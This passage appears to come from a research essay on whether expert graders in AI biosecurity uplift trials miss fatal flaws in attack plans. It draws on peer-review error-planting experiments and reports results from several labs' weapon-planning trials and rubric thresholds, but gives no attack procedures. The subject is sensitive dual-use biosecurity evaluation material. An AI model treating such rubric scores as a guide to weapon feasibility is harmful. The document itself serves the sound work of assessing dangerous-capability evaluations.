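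A bias of 0.4 points is 4% of a scale from 0 to 10. Amazon's trial counted a difference of at least 10% of the scale as material uplift, so a bias of that size couldn't produce material uplift on its own. If it affected only the AI arm, it could raise a true difference of 7% above that threshold.

Experts sometimes prefer the harder text. Feld and colleagues describe a 1980 experiment in which Armstrong simplified the conclusions of four management papers and found that academics then rated them less favourably. Four papers is a very small sample, and Armstrong did the rewriting himself. But Kusumegi and colleagues saw a similar pattern in manuscripts written without LLMs, where harder prose was associated with a higher chance of publication. Difficult writing can evidently impress specialists too, perhaps because they mistake it for depth, and a model can produce it as easily as fluent writing.

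The most encouraging evidence comes from the same preprints. In LLM-assisted manuscripts, the pattern reversed, and more complex writing went with a lower chance of publication. It also went with lower scores from expert referees at ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference, so elaborate prose from a model apparently didn't impress them.

Kusumegi and colleagues caution that they can't establish cause, and their data end in June 2024. The result is also hard to apply to hidden errors, because a weak paper can get a low score that is still higher than it deserves, and only a comparison with the same paper in plainer prose would reveal that.

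A similar problem arises in medicine. Elangovan and colleagues sampled 19 papers from leading medical journals and found that nine used rating scales to judge whether model output was factually correct and complete. They warn that researchers could wrongly conclude from such ratings that a model is as thorough as a doctor. Their position paper applies findings from psychology, and they did not test whether physicians give higher marks to fluent but wrong answers. They recommend splitting an answer into single facts before judging it, which would at least make an overall impression less useful as a shortcut.

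Specialist knowledge may even make some errors easier to miss. Psychologists have found that statements feel easier to read when people know them to be true. An expert who recognises a standard technique may therefore read the passage quickly and miss one wrong quantity in it.

### When graders suspect an AI

Graders in a blinded trial can still guess which plans had help from a model. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared raw language models with versions that developers had trained further to act as assistants. The most accurate detection program it tested flagged 98.5% of the assistants' passages as AI-written, against 9.2% of the raw models'. The further training seems to leave a recognisable style, with polished phrasing and a very regular structure, which remains after "the LLM told me" is deleted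 from a plan.

Some people can recognise AI's writing style without software. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) describes clues that practised readers use, such as favourite words like "delve" and examples listed in threes. These clues also mislead them. When these readers wrongly judged human writing to be AI-generated, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary.

Readers in Akpinar and colleagues' study did no better than chance at identifying the source of an abstract. Of 33 abstracts that a model had written entirely, they correctly identified three and attributed 20 to a human alone. One reader credited a model's abstract to "a well educated researcher". The model was a small one from 2024, so readers might find a current model's style easier or harder to recognise.

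The guesses affected the ratings whether or not they were right, and readers tended to favour abstracts they believed a person had written. A grader who suspects AI may therefore mark a plan down, which would work against fluency bias. A grader who mistakes the model's fluency for human expertise may credit the participant with knowledge they don't have. Researchers could find out which happens more often by asking graders to guess the trial arm after scoring each plan.

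### Learning to distrust a fluent text

Experience can weaken or reverse people's tendency to believe statements that are easy to process. Unkelbach showed that people can learn to treat ease as a sign of falsehood if easy statements keep turning out to be false.

The Czech study found something similar for a different skill, telling human writing from a model's. Milička and colleagues showed readers pairs of passages, one human and one model-written, and told half of the readers after each pair which was the model's. Those readers identified the human passage 65% of the time, compared with 55% for readers who got no feedback until the end. Readers without immediate feedback did worst when they were most confident, and they tended to assume that the passage that was easier to read was the human one.

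Graders of attack plans never find out whether the plans they judge would work, so years of grading need not make them any warier of fluent text. Researchers can provide the missing feedback by putting seeded errors (deliberate mistakes) into a text, which also lets them measure how many errors experts overlook.

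## How many hidden errors expert reviewers find

In the 1990s, medical editors began planting errors in manuscripts to see how many their reviewers would catch. These experiments measure how often reviewers overlook flaws, not whether they overrate flawed work by scoring it too high. A grader can make either mistake without the other. A baker who finds a bread recipe pompous might give it four out of ten without noticing that the boiling water kills the yeast. Another might notice, deduct the one point that the rubric allows for that step, and give it nine.

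In a 1998 experiment at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, Fiona Godlee and two colleagues inserted eight errors into a paper that the journal was about to publish and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 replied. On average, they commented on two of the errors. Nobody found more than five, and 16% found none. Hiding the authors' names from some reviewers made no significant difference to how many errors they found, but it seems to have affected their verdicts. Reviewers who didn't know the names had about half the odds of recommending rejection, a difference on the edge of statistical significance.

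### Miss rate and recognition rate

Suppose a grader reads 100 plans, of which 80 contain a fatal flaw and 20 would work:

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatally flawed plans | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Workable plans | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 39 | 61 | 100 |

The grader in the table passes 24 of the 80 flawed plans, a miss rate of 30%, and 15 of the 20 workable ones, a recognition rate of 75%. Neither rate means much alone, since a grader who fails every plan has a miss rate of zero but also a recognition rate of zero. The percentage of correct verdicts is a poor measure of skill when most plans are flawed, because the grader who fails every plan would be right about 80 of the 100, while the grader in the table is right about 71.

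This grader catches 70% of the flawed plans, but 24 of the 39 plans it passes are flawed. If only 20 of the hundred plans were flawed, the grader would, at the same error rates, pass 6 flawed plans and 60 workable ones. The reliability of a pass therefore depends on how common flaws are as well as on the grader.

### Errors planted in journal papers

Also in 1998, William Baxt and colleagues reported sending reviewers for *Annals of Emergency Medicine* a paper on a fictitious trial of a migraine treatment, with 10 major errors and 13 minor ones. The 203 reviewers who responded found about a third of the major errors. Those who recommended rejection found 39% of them, and the few who recommended acceptance found 17%. Two thirds of the reviewers didn't notice that the results failed to support the conclusions.

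The largest experiment also tested whether training helps. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) disguised three published trials about ways of organising clinical work and put nine major and five minor errors into each. They chose topics that any medical reviewer could follow. Reviewers for the *BMJ* read the first paper before training. One group then attended a one-day workshop, another received a self-teaching package, and a control group got neither. The second paper followed two to three months after the training, and the third after about six months.

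Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) later analysed 607 reviewers from this trial in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*. On average, the reviewers found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. *Keep calm and carry on* gives a standard deviation of 1.9 errors for the first paper, so some reviewers found four or five and others hardly any.

These figures may understate how many errors the reviewers could find. Schroter and colleagues point out that some may have stopped looking once they had found enough to justify rejecting the paper. The control group found an average of only 2.13 of the nine major errors in the second paper, yet 76% of the group recommended rejecting it.

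A reviewer can therefore overlook most of the errors and still reach the right verdict, provided the paper has plenty of them. If a reviewer finds each flaw with probability d, independently of the others, the chance of overlooking all k flaws is

(1 − d)ᵏ

Reviewers of the first *BMJ* paper found an average of 2.58 of its nine errors, so d, the chance of catching any given error, was 0.29. At that rate, a reviewer would miss every flaw 5% of the time if there were nine, 36% if there were three, and 71% if there were one. A grader is therefore more likely to miss all the flaws in a better plan, because it has fewer of them.

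The formula slightly overestimates how well reviewers perform. It predicts that 10% of reviewers in Godlee's experiment would find none of the eight errors, but 16% found none. This is probably because reviewers differ in skill and effort, so the misses are concentrated among certain reviewers. Errors also differ in how often reviewers catch them. In Schroter's papers, reviewers most often caught biased randomization, a textbook fault in which the method of assigning patients favours one treatment. For each paper, more than 60% of the reviewers who rejected it spotted this fault, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't. Reviewers were worse at catching errors concerning the context of the study.

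### What training achieved

On the second paper, reviewers who had taught themselves found an average of 3.14 of the nine major errors and those who had attended the workshop found 2.96, against 2.13 in the control group. The trained reviewers found about one more error than the control group but still missed about two thirds of the nine. On the third paper, the averages were 3.37, 3.18 and 2.71, respectively. The control group's average had risen more than the trained groups' averages, and after adjustment the difference was no longer statistically significant.

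The effect on verdicts was clearer. On the second paper, 92% of the self-taught group recommended rejection, against 76% of the control group, and on the third the figures were 91% and 74%. Every paper in the trial deserved rejection, so it is impossible to tell whether training made these reviewers better judges or merely stricter ones. Including a sound paper would have shown how often reviewers recognized one.

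The training helped reviewers less than they expected. Before reviewing the second paper, 81% of those who attended the workshop thought it would improve their reviews. Editors then rated those reviews only 0.16 points higher than the control group's on a five-point scale. Schroter and colleagues had set 0.4 points as the smallest difference that would matter to a journal.

*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pools this trial with three others, covering 616 reviewers. The interventions included courses, feedback and mentoring. On average, they had no effect on the quality of reports, though results varied a good deal between trials.

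Choosing better-qualified reviewers may not do much to help find errors. *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers* (Callaham and Tercier, 2007) compared the backgrounds of 306 reviewers with editors' ratings of 2,856 of their reviews. Academic rank and formal training in statistics or critical appraisal did not predict who wrote better reviews. Editors' ratings aren't a count of errors found, and all the reviewers were already experienced. Still, developers who report only their graders' degrees and years of service give weak evidence of how well those graders find mistakes.

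### Invented references that passed review

The planted errors above predate language models. Invented references are a more recent test, and they are unambiguous errors because anyone can check whether a cited paper exists.

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, assigns three to five expert reviewers to each paper. The detection company GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the papers accepted in 2025 and confirmed 100 invented references in 53 of them. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) sorted these references by type. Two thirds were completely invented, and about a quarter mixed real details with false ones, such as real authors with a title they never wrote. Four had working links to real but unrelated papers. GPTZero also found more than 50 invented references in papers submitted to ICLR 2026, another leading conference. Reviewers had rated some of those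 papers 8 out of 10.

Reviewers could have spotted a few of the errors without looking anything up. One accepted paper cited a work by "Firstname Lastname and Others", and another cited "John Smith and Jane Doe". An expert who read either citation would see that something was wrong, so the reviewers probably never read them. These cases are therefore better evidence of what reviewers skip than of what they are unable to find. Skipping the reference list is also defensible, since one false citation rarely ruins a paper.

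Counts of published errors can't supply a miss rate, because nobody knows how many invented references reviewers caught. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They took 2,241 biology preprints with references that they couldn't match to any known work and compared them with the versions that journals later published. They estimated that 85.3% of the invented references survived. This may overstate how many get through, because it leaves out papers that journals rejected, perhaps sometimes for their invented references. But reviewers may not have caught all the references that disappeared, since authors may have noticed some themselves or cut the passage for another reason.

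*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found 20 papers with invented references at three leading language-technology conferences in 2024 and 275 in 2025, or 2.6% of that year's papers. Testers reported in 2026 that Anthropic's newest models seldom invent sources. The two findings are compatible because papers take months to appear and many more authors were using models, including older ones.

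### Errors planted in laboratory protocols

A protocol is closer to an attack plan than a journal article is, because its reader has to judge whether a procedure will work. BioLP-bench, which Igor Ivanov created in 2024, uses ordinary laboratory protocols. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes the task as finding the mistake that would make an experiment fail while ignoring harmless changes. Developers use the test mainly on models, but Ivanov also gave it to graduate students in biology, who scored 38%.

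Readers in OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench know that a procedure failed and what the failure looked like, which graders of attack plans never know. According to *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 protocols that they had used themselves, then introduced subtle mistakes and described how each experiment would go wrong. Twelve other scientists with doctorates tried to answer the resulting questions, and even the 80th-percentile score was only 36.4%. However, finding the mistakes required hands-on knowledge that is hard to get from reading.

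People do far better when they can choose from a list of answers. ProtocolQA, a test by the research organisation FutureHouse, also asks about faulty protocols but is multiple-choice, and human experts scored 79% on it. FutureHouse recommends checking multiple-choice results against open answers. Part of the gap is probably because readers can use the listed answers to work out where to look, but the two tests also used different protocols and different people.

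| Test | Readers | What they had to go on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues | 221 journal reviewers | The paper | 2 of 8 errors (25%) |
| Schroter and colleagues, before training | *BMJ* reviewers | The paper, and the knowledge that it was part of a study | 2.58 of 9 major errors (29%) |
| Schroter and colleagues, self-taught group | *BMJ* reviewers | The same, after training | 3.14 of 9 major errors (35%) |
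| BioLP-bench | Graduate students | The knowledge that one mistake was fatal | 38% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 12 scientists with doctorates | A description of the failure | 36.4% at the 80th percentile |
| ProtocolQA | Human experts | A list of possible answers | 79% |

The rows differ too much in difficulty to rank strictly, but in all of them experts who had to locate the error unaided usually missed it. People wrote the protocols in TroubleshootingBench, so its results don't measure how much harder errors are to find in text written by a model.

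Human checking can work well for clinical notes. *For the record*, a 2026 review of software that drafts medical notes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition drafts from 63.6% to 7.8%. Doctors who correct such a draft can compare it with their own memory of the visit, and a misheard word often makes its sentence nonsensical. Someone grading an attack plan has no such memory to check it against. The review adds that omissions may be especially hard to catch.

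### What makes an error easier to find

More time should help reviewers find errors, but it isn't enough. Reviewers in the *BMJ* trial spent nearly two hours on a paper, far longer than the 4.5 minutes typical of the economists in the writing experiment, and still missed most of the errors. All three groups spent less time on the third paper than on the earlier ones, yet found slightly more errors in it. How reviewers use the time probably matters more. Checking the 39 references in the median language-technology paper at two minutes each would take 78 minutes, leaving little of a two-hour review for the argument. Sakai and colleagues add that conferences now penalise late reviews, which encourages reviewers to finish rather than check.

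Invented references are also hard to catch because they are rare. Zhao and colleagues estimate that by August 2025, about 0.27% of references in a large archive of medical papers were invented. A reviewer who picked references at random would have to check about 370 to expect to find one, and few people keep checking when they almost never find anything. Of the affected papers that Ansari examined, 92% had only one or two invented references, surrounded by real ones.

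Reviewers' unfamiliarity with a subject may matter most for errors that can only be caught by knowing the literature. Sakai and colleagues think that only someone working close to the cited topic is likely to notice an invented paper, and that reviewers increasingly have to judge unfamiliar subjects. They didn't test this explanation. The *BMJ* results suggest that unfamiliarity doesn't explain every missed error, because Schroter and colleagues deliberately chose subjects that every reviewer could understand.

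Telling reviewers to look for errors has an uncertain effect. One group in Godlee's experiment didn't know it was in a study, and the researchers found no significant differences between groups. Some of Schroter's reviewers found the original articles online. A few of them realised that someone had corrupted the text and searched harder, while others assumed that a published paper must be sound.

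Maxim Topaz, a health-AI researcher at Columbia University, told Lin Zichen (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary and had checked all the references because he knew such tools invent sources. A journal editor then questioned one, which turned out to be invented. Topaz later led an audit of about 2.5 million biomedical papers. When his team ran its check, 98.4% of the papers with invented references had been neither corrected nor retracted.

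### How far journal reviewers resemble plan graders

In some respects, a plan grader has an easier job than a peer reviewer. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) notes that journals and conferences rely on reviewers who almost always work unpaid, many of them early in their careers and already overloaded. Reviewers also have to decide whether a paper is new and interesting, which takes attention away from whether it is right. Developers pay their graders and give them a rubric. If the rubric has a gate for a particular flaw, the grader knows to look for it. The rubric helps less with flaws its author didn't foresee.

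Graders can also expect beginners' plans to contain flaws, often several, so by the formula above they will probably catch at least one. They don't have that advantage with a strong plan that has only one flaw left, and the plan may pass if they miss it.

Attack plans are harder to grade because they may span laboratory work, engineering, transport and secrecy, and few people know all of these well. Amazon's mix of technical and operational graders helps. If two technical experts each have an independent 70% chance of overlooking a flaw, there is a 49% chance that both overlook it. But if both trust the same smooth paragraph, the second expert adds little, just as the third and fourth reviewers at NeurIPS added little when none of the reviewers read the references.

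Journal reviewers also look for a different kind of error, faults in reasoning about existing data, while plan graders have to imagine how a procedure could go wrong. BioLP-bench and TroubleshootingBench are closer to that task, and experts do hardly better on them than journal reviewers do on papers. It is reasonable to expect paid graders with a good rubric to find more than 30% of the errors, but these experiments don't support assuming that they find nearly all of them.

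## What published trials show about graders and flawed plans

The earliest exercises in AI-assisted attack planning had no control group. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review of early research, describes one from 2023 in which three groups of three or four students without scientific training used chatbots to learn how someone might prepare a biological attack. The chatbots gave them information, but nobody tried the same task with a search engine, so the exercise couldn't show whether the chatbots helped more than a search engine would have.

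A 2024 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, compared attack plans from teams that had only the internet with plans from teams that also had a language model from the summer of 2023. The 45 participants, who had varied experience of biology and language models, worked in 15 teams. Experts scored how viable each team's plan was. Gupta and colleagues report that viability did not differ significantly between the two conditions (p = 0.64). If the models had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least as large as RAND's about 64% of the time.

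RAND's result is weak evidence that the models were useless. Even if RAND had split its 15 teams evenly, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large. The teams also used public versions of the models, which sometimes refused to help. The experts found that plans written with a model had major flaws and were extremely unlikely to succeed. When most plans are that bad, a viability scale can't distinguish them well.

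OpenAI tested 50 biology experts with doctorates and 50 students in a trial published in 2024. Some had GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the experts among them used a research version with weaker safeguards. On 10-point scales, experts with the model scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 higher for completeness than experts without it. The students' gains were 0.25 and 0.41. None of these differences was statistically significant.

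OpenAI noted that people with the model tended to write longer answers, so a higher completeness score might mean only that they wrote more down. The students' gain in completeness was about the same as the 0.4 points that professional editing added to economics papers on a similar scale. Better presentation alone could therefore produce a gain of that size, though nobody tested whether it did.

In a trial described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta gave two-person teams six hours to plan a biological or chemical attack. Specialists in biology, chemistry and operational planning rated four stages of each plan on qualities such as scientific accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection and probability of success. Meta pooled the ratings into one score per plan and found no significant uplift. It had run a preliminary study to check that its sample would be large enough, which makes its null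 result more informative than RAND's. But pooling can hide a fatal flaw even when the graders have seen it. If a stage earned 9 out of 10 each for accuracy, detail and avoiding detection but 1 for probability of success, an equally weighted average would be 7.

### A score of 63% and no workable plan

In May 2025, Anthropic published a trial with much larger differences between the arms. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control arm had basic internet resources. One AI arm also had Claude Opus 4, and the other had the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, both without safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric covering the key steps.

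| Arm | Average score | Uplift as a ratio | Participants with no critical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 | 0 |

If the ± figures are standard deviations, the gap between Opus 4 and the control arm is nearly three times the spread within each group and is unlikely to be due to chance. If they are standard errors, the gap is about twice its standard error, which is borderline evidence of a real difference.

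Every participant's plan had critical failures. If those failures were fatal, as the name implies, none of the plans would have worked, so AI assistance raised rubric scores by 38 percentage points without producing any more workable plans. In that case, the trial shows that a plan can earn most of the available points and still be certain to fail.

The points may still be useful. Anthropic described its grading as a measure of how close participants came to a working solution, and a nearly finished plan could matter if the attacker had time to repair it or could ask someone for help. But points are a poor measure of how much repair a plan needs, because a single remaining flaw might take ten minutes to correct or might never be corrected.

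The choice of rubric also affects measured uplift. Anthropic had earlier run the trial with Claude Sonnet 3.7. To compare that model with the new ones, it used a ratio of 1.53 from Deloitte's updated rubric. A ratio from the old rubric wouldn't have been comparable, because changing which steps earn points can raise one arm's average more than the other's.

Anthropic considered the scoring of a simpler test in the same document unreliable because people had graded it. Outside experts marked answers to 33 questions about biological weapons, using a separate rubric for each question. Opus 4 did better than human experts on 17 questions and Sonnet 3.7 on 18. Graders seem unlikely to be more reliable on a long plan, where they also have to work out how one answer affects the next.

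### Points and gates in the virology trials

Anthropic then tried a more specialised task, in which PhD-level biologists had to write a complete laboratory protocol for reconstructing a virus. Deloitte designed the trial and its rubric. By April 2026, when it published the Claude Mythos Preview results, Anthropic had results for several models, scored both in points and on 18 gates. In the table, a perfect point score is 1.

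| What participants used | Days allowed | Average point score | Average critical failures out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 | 0.64 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 0.61 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 | 0.52 | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Internet only (2026) | 3 | 0.37 | 11.6 |

The control arm's 11.6 failures come from an online summary, *Claude Mythos Preview*. That summary gives Opus 4.6 an average of 6.5, while Anthropic reports 6.6, so the control arm's figure may also be slightly off. The groups were small, with 12 people using Mythos Preview, 10 each using Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and 6 in the 2026 control arm.

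The five groups rank in the same order on points and on critical failures, but the gaps between them differ. The Opus 4.6 and Opus 4 groups are almost tied on points, yet people using Opus 4 had nearly two more critical failures on average.

Both measures depend on the same reading of the same plan, so a flaw the graders miss distorts both in the same direction. The matching order therefore doesn't rule out that the graders gave points for polish.

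Measured uplift also depends on whether one compares points or gates. The Mythos Preview group scored 1.7 times as many points as the control group and cleared 2.1 times as many gates, an average of 13.7 against 6.4. Nobody in either group produced a complete protocol.

The best of the 12 Mythos Preview protocols still had two critical failures, and ten had at least four. Anthropic also ran the model five times without biologists, giving it additional tools, and the resulting protocols averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as those by biologists who used the model. Five runs are too few for a close comparison, but the result suggests that the biologists either removed few of the model's fatal errors or introduced about as many as they removed.

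#### A benchmark that moved

By November 2025, Anthropic had decided in advance that it would be an important sign of rising capability if the AI arm scored more than twice as many points as its control arm or averaged fewer than 4.5 critical failures. The Opus 4.5 group came close to the first threshold, scoring 1.97 times as many points as its control arm, and averaged 5.8 critical failures.

In February 2026, Anthropic lowered the limit for failures from 4.5 to 1.8. It had consulted experts and thought the new figure better represented the obstacles people face when physically carrying out a complex protocol. Two months later, the Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 failures, which would have met the old limit but was well above the new one.

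The timing looks convenient, but there is a good argument for the stricter limit. Suppose a plan has the same chance of failing each gate and the gates are independent. If the average number of failures is f, the chance that a plan clears all 18 gates is

(1 − f/18)¹⁸

Under the formula, about 0.6% of plans are clean when the average is 4.5 failures, and 15% are clean when it is 1.8. The old limit would therefore have flagged a model whose users almost never produced a clean plan, while the new one is closer to the point where clean plans become fairly common. Real failures probably cluster in the weaker plans, so clean plans may appear somewhat sooner than the formula predicts.

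The February document also reports a lower average score for the Opus 4.5 group (0.61 instead of 0.668) and fewer critical failures (5.6 instead of 5.8). This is a little odd, since fewer failures would normally go with a higher score, and it shows that a change in the scoring or the data can affect the two measures in ways that don't match. If the control average stayed the same, the lower score would reduce uplift from 1.97 to about 1.8.

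The models are harder to compare because the test conditions differed. People using Opus 4.5 did better on both measures than people using the newer Opus 4.6, but the Opus 4.5 group could spread their 16 working hours over four days instead of three. With ten people in each group, luck could also explain the difference. The evidence for a difference from the control arm is stronger, because Anthropic found that the Mythos Preview group's protocols were significantly better than the control arm's.

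#### Points for writing everything down

A model can also lose points by being brief. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on a virology task that models do without a human participant, while Mythos Preview had scored 0.81. Mythos 5's answers were typically shorter and often skipped small steps that the rubric rewarded. Anthropic did not think Mythos 5 was less capable than Mythos Preview.

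The same thing could happen in a trial with people. A biologist working from web pages might leave out a routine step that any colleague would fill in, while a model would spell it out. The AI arm would then gain points even if both plans would work equally well in a laboratory. Like fluency bias, this would make the AI arm look better than it is, but the grader would be applying the rubric correctly.

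### Trials of novel plans

Scientists have published work on the virology task, so a grader can compare a protocol with a known answer. Several trials in 2026 required something new, so their graders had no known answer to use for comparison.

| Task and model | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Novel biological workflows, Opus 4.6 | 20 molecular biologists with doctorates, some with the model and some with only the internet | About twice the control arm's score, but no plan broadly judged highly creative or likely to succeed |
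| Catastrophic scenarios, Mythos Preview | 10 PhD-level biologists, all with the model | No plan judged both highly uplifted and likely to succeed |
| Catastrophic scenarios, Mythos 5 | 5 teams of three, all with the model | No plan free of critical gaps after stress-testing |
| Novel chemical agents, Mythos 5 | 7 chemists with the model and 3 with only the internet | Moderate uplift, with attack plans that looked plausible on paper |

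In the first of these trials, participants had up to 20 hours over three days, and several experts, including specialists and former government staff, graded each report. Anthropic had said beforehand that it would be concerned if the two arms differed significantly and at least some participants fully succeeded. Requiring a full success is a sensible precaution, because the average score could double even if every plan still failed.

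In the Mythos Preview scenario trial, participants had up to 16 hours, and specialists found technical gaps in even the highest-rated plans. These graders evidently criticised the details of plans that were impressive overall. But the gaps they found don't show how many others they missed.

Participants may have a more favourable view than graders. Each Mythos 5 team had a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift across most of the process, but all five plans still had critical gaps. Participants can feel greatly helped by a confident answer that turns out to be wrong.

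In expert red teaming, specialists who developed scenarios with Mythos 5 rated their own results as largely feasible. They were more expert than the people in the scenario trial, so their plans may well have been better. But no independent grader's score appears alongside theirs, so we can't tell whether they overrated plans they had helped to write.

Anthropic reported significant uplift in the chemistry trial, but the control arm had only three people, so one unusually strong or weak participant could change its average a lot. The attack plans also relied on untested physical assumptions and on increases in scale that the model couldn't work out, so the graders could establish only that the plans were "plausible on paper."

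### Generalists who matched specialists

The most surprising scores came from a defensive exercise for Mythos 5, in which six PhD-level biologists each worked with an expert in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to design a strategy for protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, including two world-leading experts, and the other three were general microbiologists.

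Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The independent experts who graded the work estimated that it would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic called this its strongest single sign that Mythos 5 might be approaching the threshold for novel weapons, and suggested that access to the model had cancelled out the difference in specialist knowledge.

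Six teams is a very small sample. If specialist knowledge made no difference and every order of finish were equally likely, generalists would take the top two places one time in five. The result fits the idea that the model closed the gap, but the same result would not be very surprising if specialists still had a modest advantage.

Anthropic reported a second round in September 2026, with Mythos 5.1. Two specialist teams scored slightly higher than three generalist teams. The same graders read all five submissions and could not reliably tell which ones the specialists had written. The strongest generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure and received the highest score for innovation.

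#### Did the model close the gap, or did the graders miss it?

Frontier Design Group, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, concluded that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of specialist knowledge, and Anthropic agreed. The graders knew the field and had no obvious reason to favour the generalists. Seven of the nine participants who were asked said they could not have completed the task without the model, so it clearly contributed a great deal. It could plausibly have supplied the published knowledge that a microbiologist lacked.

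The other possibility is that specialists wrote better plans and the graders missed what made them better. Frontier Design Group thought specialists kept a modest advantage because they noticed minor technical details and could direct the model towards alternatives. Graders can easily miss such details too, and a single detail may determine whether a plan works.

The model's errors give some support to this second explanation. Users who couldn't challenge Mythos 5.1 carried more of its mistakes forward, so the generalists' plans should contain more of them. If the graders saw little difference, either the model had few chances to make such mistakes in this task or the graders missed some.

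The Mythos Preview tester warned that errors are harder to recognise outside one's own field, and this applies to graders too. A grader who knows the disease well but has never bred a resistant crop may be most impressed by the half of the plan they are least able to check.

A third possible explanation for the close scores is that the model kept giving the teams similar ideas, so they submitted similar plans. Both experts and generalists who tested Mythos 5.1 reported that it converged on the same design however they prompted it. If that happened here, a fatal flaw in the shared design would affect every team, and comparing the teams would not reveal it.

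The exercise can't show which of these explanations is right, because no teams worked without AI. Such teams would show how large the gap between specialists and generalists was to begin with. To find out whether the graders could see a gap, Anthropic would also need to give them plans with known flaws.

### Small panels and disagreement between experts

Graders on small panels can differ widely in their judgments. Three chemistry experts rated the help that Mythos 5.1 had given them on a scale from 0 to 4. Two gave it a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist. The third gave it a 0, meaning it provided no useful information beyond textbooks or a simple web search. The average of 2 describes none of their experiences. They had worked in separate sessions, so they may have seen different behaviour rather than disagreed about the same behaviour.

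MCNAIR criticised Anthropic for relying so heavily on these judgments. It agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably did not reach the threshold for novel weapons. But it noted that the evaluations might involve fewer than ten experts, and that no outside organisation appeared to have checked the conclusion. It recommended recruiting more experts, commissioning independent assessments and developing new automated tests.

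More experts would reduce the effect of one unusually strict or lenient grader, but they wouldn't help much with an error that nearly all specialists overlook. Although automated tests avoid human fluency bias, developers can only build them for tasks whose answers a computer can check. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the release, describes Anthropic's evaluations of novel weapons as having drifted from formal tests to "vibe checks", mainly because the models kept getting top scores on the formal tests.

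Amazon's trial is by far the largest discussed here and avoids the worst problems of small samples. Amazon's framework includes a criterion for the reliability of a model's instructions, which requires that the model enable people to succeed in producing and deploying a weapon with a given frequency. Graders of written plans can only estimate that frequency. A larger trial makes their average estimate more precise but doesn't show whether it is accurate.

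In the 20-person trial that Reflection AI published in November 2026, participants had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a known virus, using either a pre-release version of the company's Beam model or its rival, Kimi K3. The company gave both models aliases, so participants didn't know which one they had. A single grader scored the plans using a rubric from Nemesys Insights. The difference between the models was not statistically significant, and one participant's score was a marked outlier.

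Reflection AI concluded that neither model offered novices material biological uplift. The comparison alone doesn't support that conclusion because it had no web-search arm, and two models that gave equally large uplift would also show no difference. Low scores for every plan could make the conclusion more plausible.

The trials also differ in their tasks, participants and rubrics. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from different kinds of studies, and recommends reporting uplift separately for users with different levels of expertise. Opus 4's ratio was 2.53 for acquisition plans and 1.82 for virology protocols. Because both the task and the participants changed between the two trials, the lower ratio does not show that the model had become less helpful.

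### The errors nobody counted

Together, the trials show that high scores and fatal flaws often occur in the same plan, and that expert graders find many of those flaws. In Anthropic's 2026 virology trial, graders recorded an average of more than four fatal flaws per protocol in the AI arm and more than eleven in the control arm. Graders swayed only by good prose would not have recorded so many.

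None of these trials appears to have published its graders' miss rate. The Mythos Preview group's average of 4.3 failures includes only those that graders noticed. The true average would be about 4.8 if graders noticed 90% of the failures, or about 6.1 if they noticed 70%.

Uncertainty about the number of flaws probably doesn't change the verdict on the plans in these trials, because a protocol with two recorded failures won't work whether it has two or three. The count becomes critical when graders find no flaws, since they are most likely to overlook everything wrong with a plan when it has only one flaw.

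Every protocol produced in Anthropic's 2026 virology trial had at least one recorded critical failure, so Anthropic didn't have to decide in that trial whether to believe a result showing none. It probably will have to as models improve.

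## Whether plan scores predict what happens when plans are carried out

Plan scores have predictive validity if high-scoring plans work more often than low-scoring ones when carried out. Nobody can check this for attack plans, but researchers have tested other kinds of plans.

If graders overrate plans that a model helped to write, those plans should lose more of their apparent merit on execution than other plans do. Suppose bakers read two sets of bread recipes. They expect 70% of the recipes written with a model to produce a good loaf, and 50% of those written without one. They then bake every recipe, and 40% of each set succeed. The AI-assisted recipes have dropped by 30 points and the others by 10. The model's advantage was 20 points on paper and zero in the oven. In general,

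difference between the drops = uplift on paper − uplift on execution

with uplift measured as a difference. If both sets had dropped by 10 points, the bakers would have been too optimistic about all the recipes but right about the gap between them.

A larger drop for the AI-assisted recipes would show that the bakers overrated them, but not why. Good prose, an ambitious method or a lot of detail might have swayed them.

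### Research ideas before and after the work

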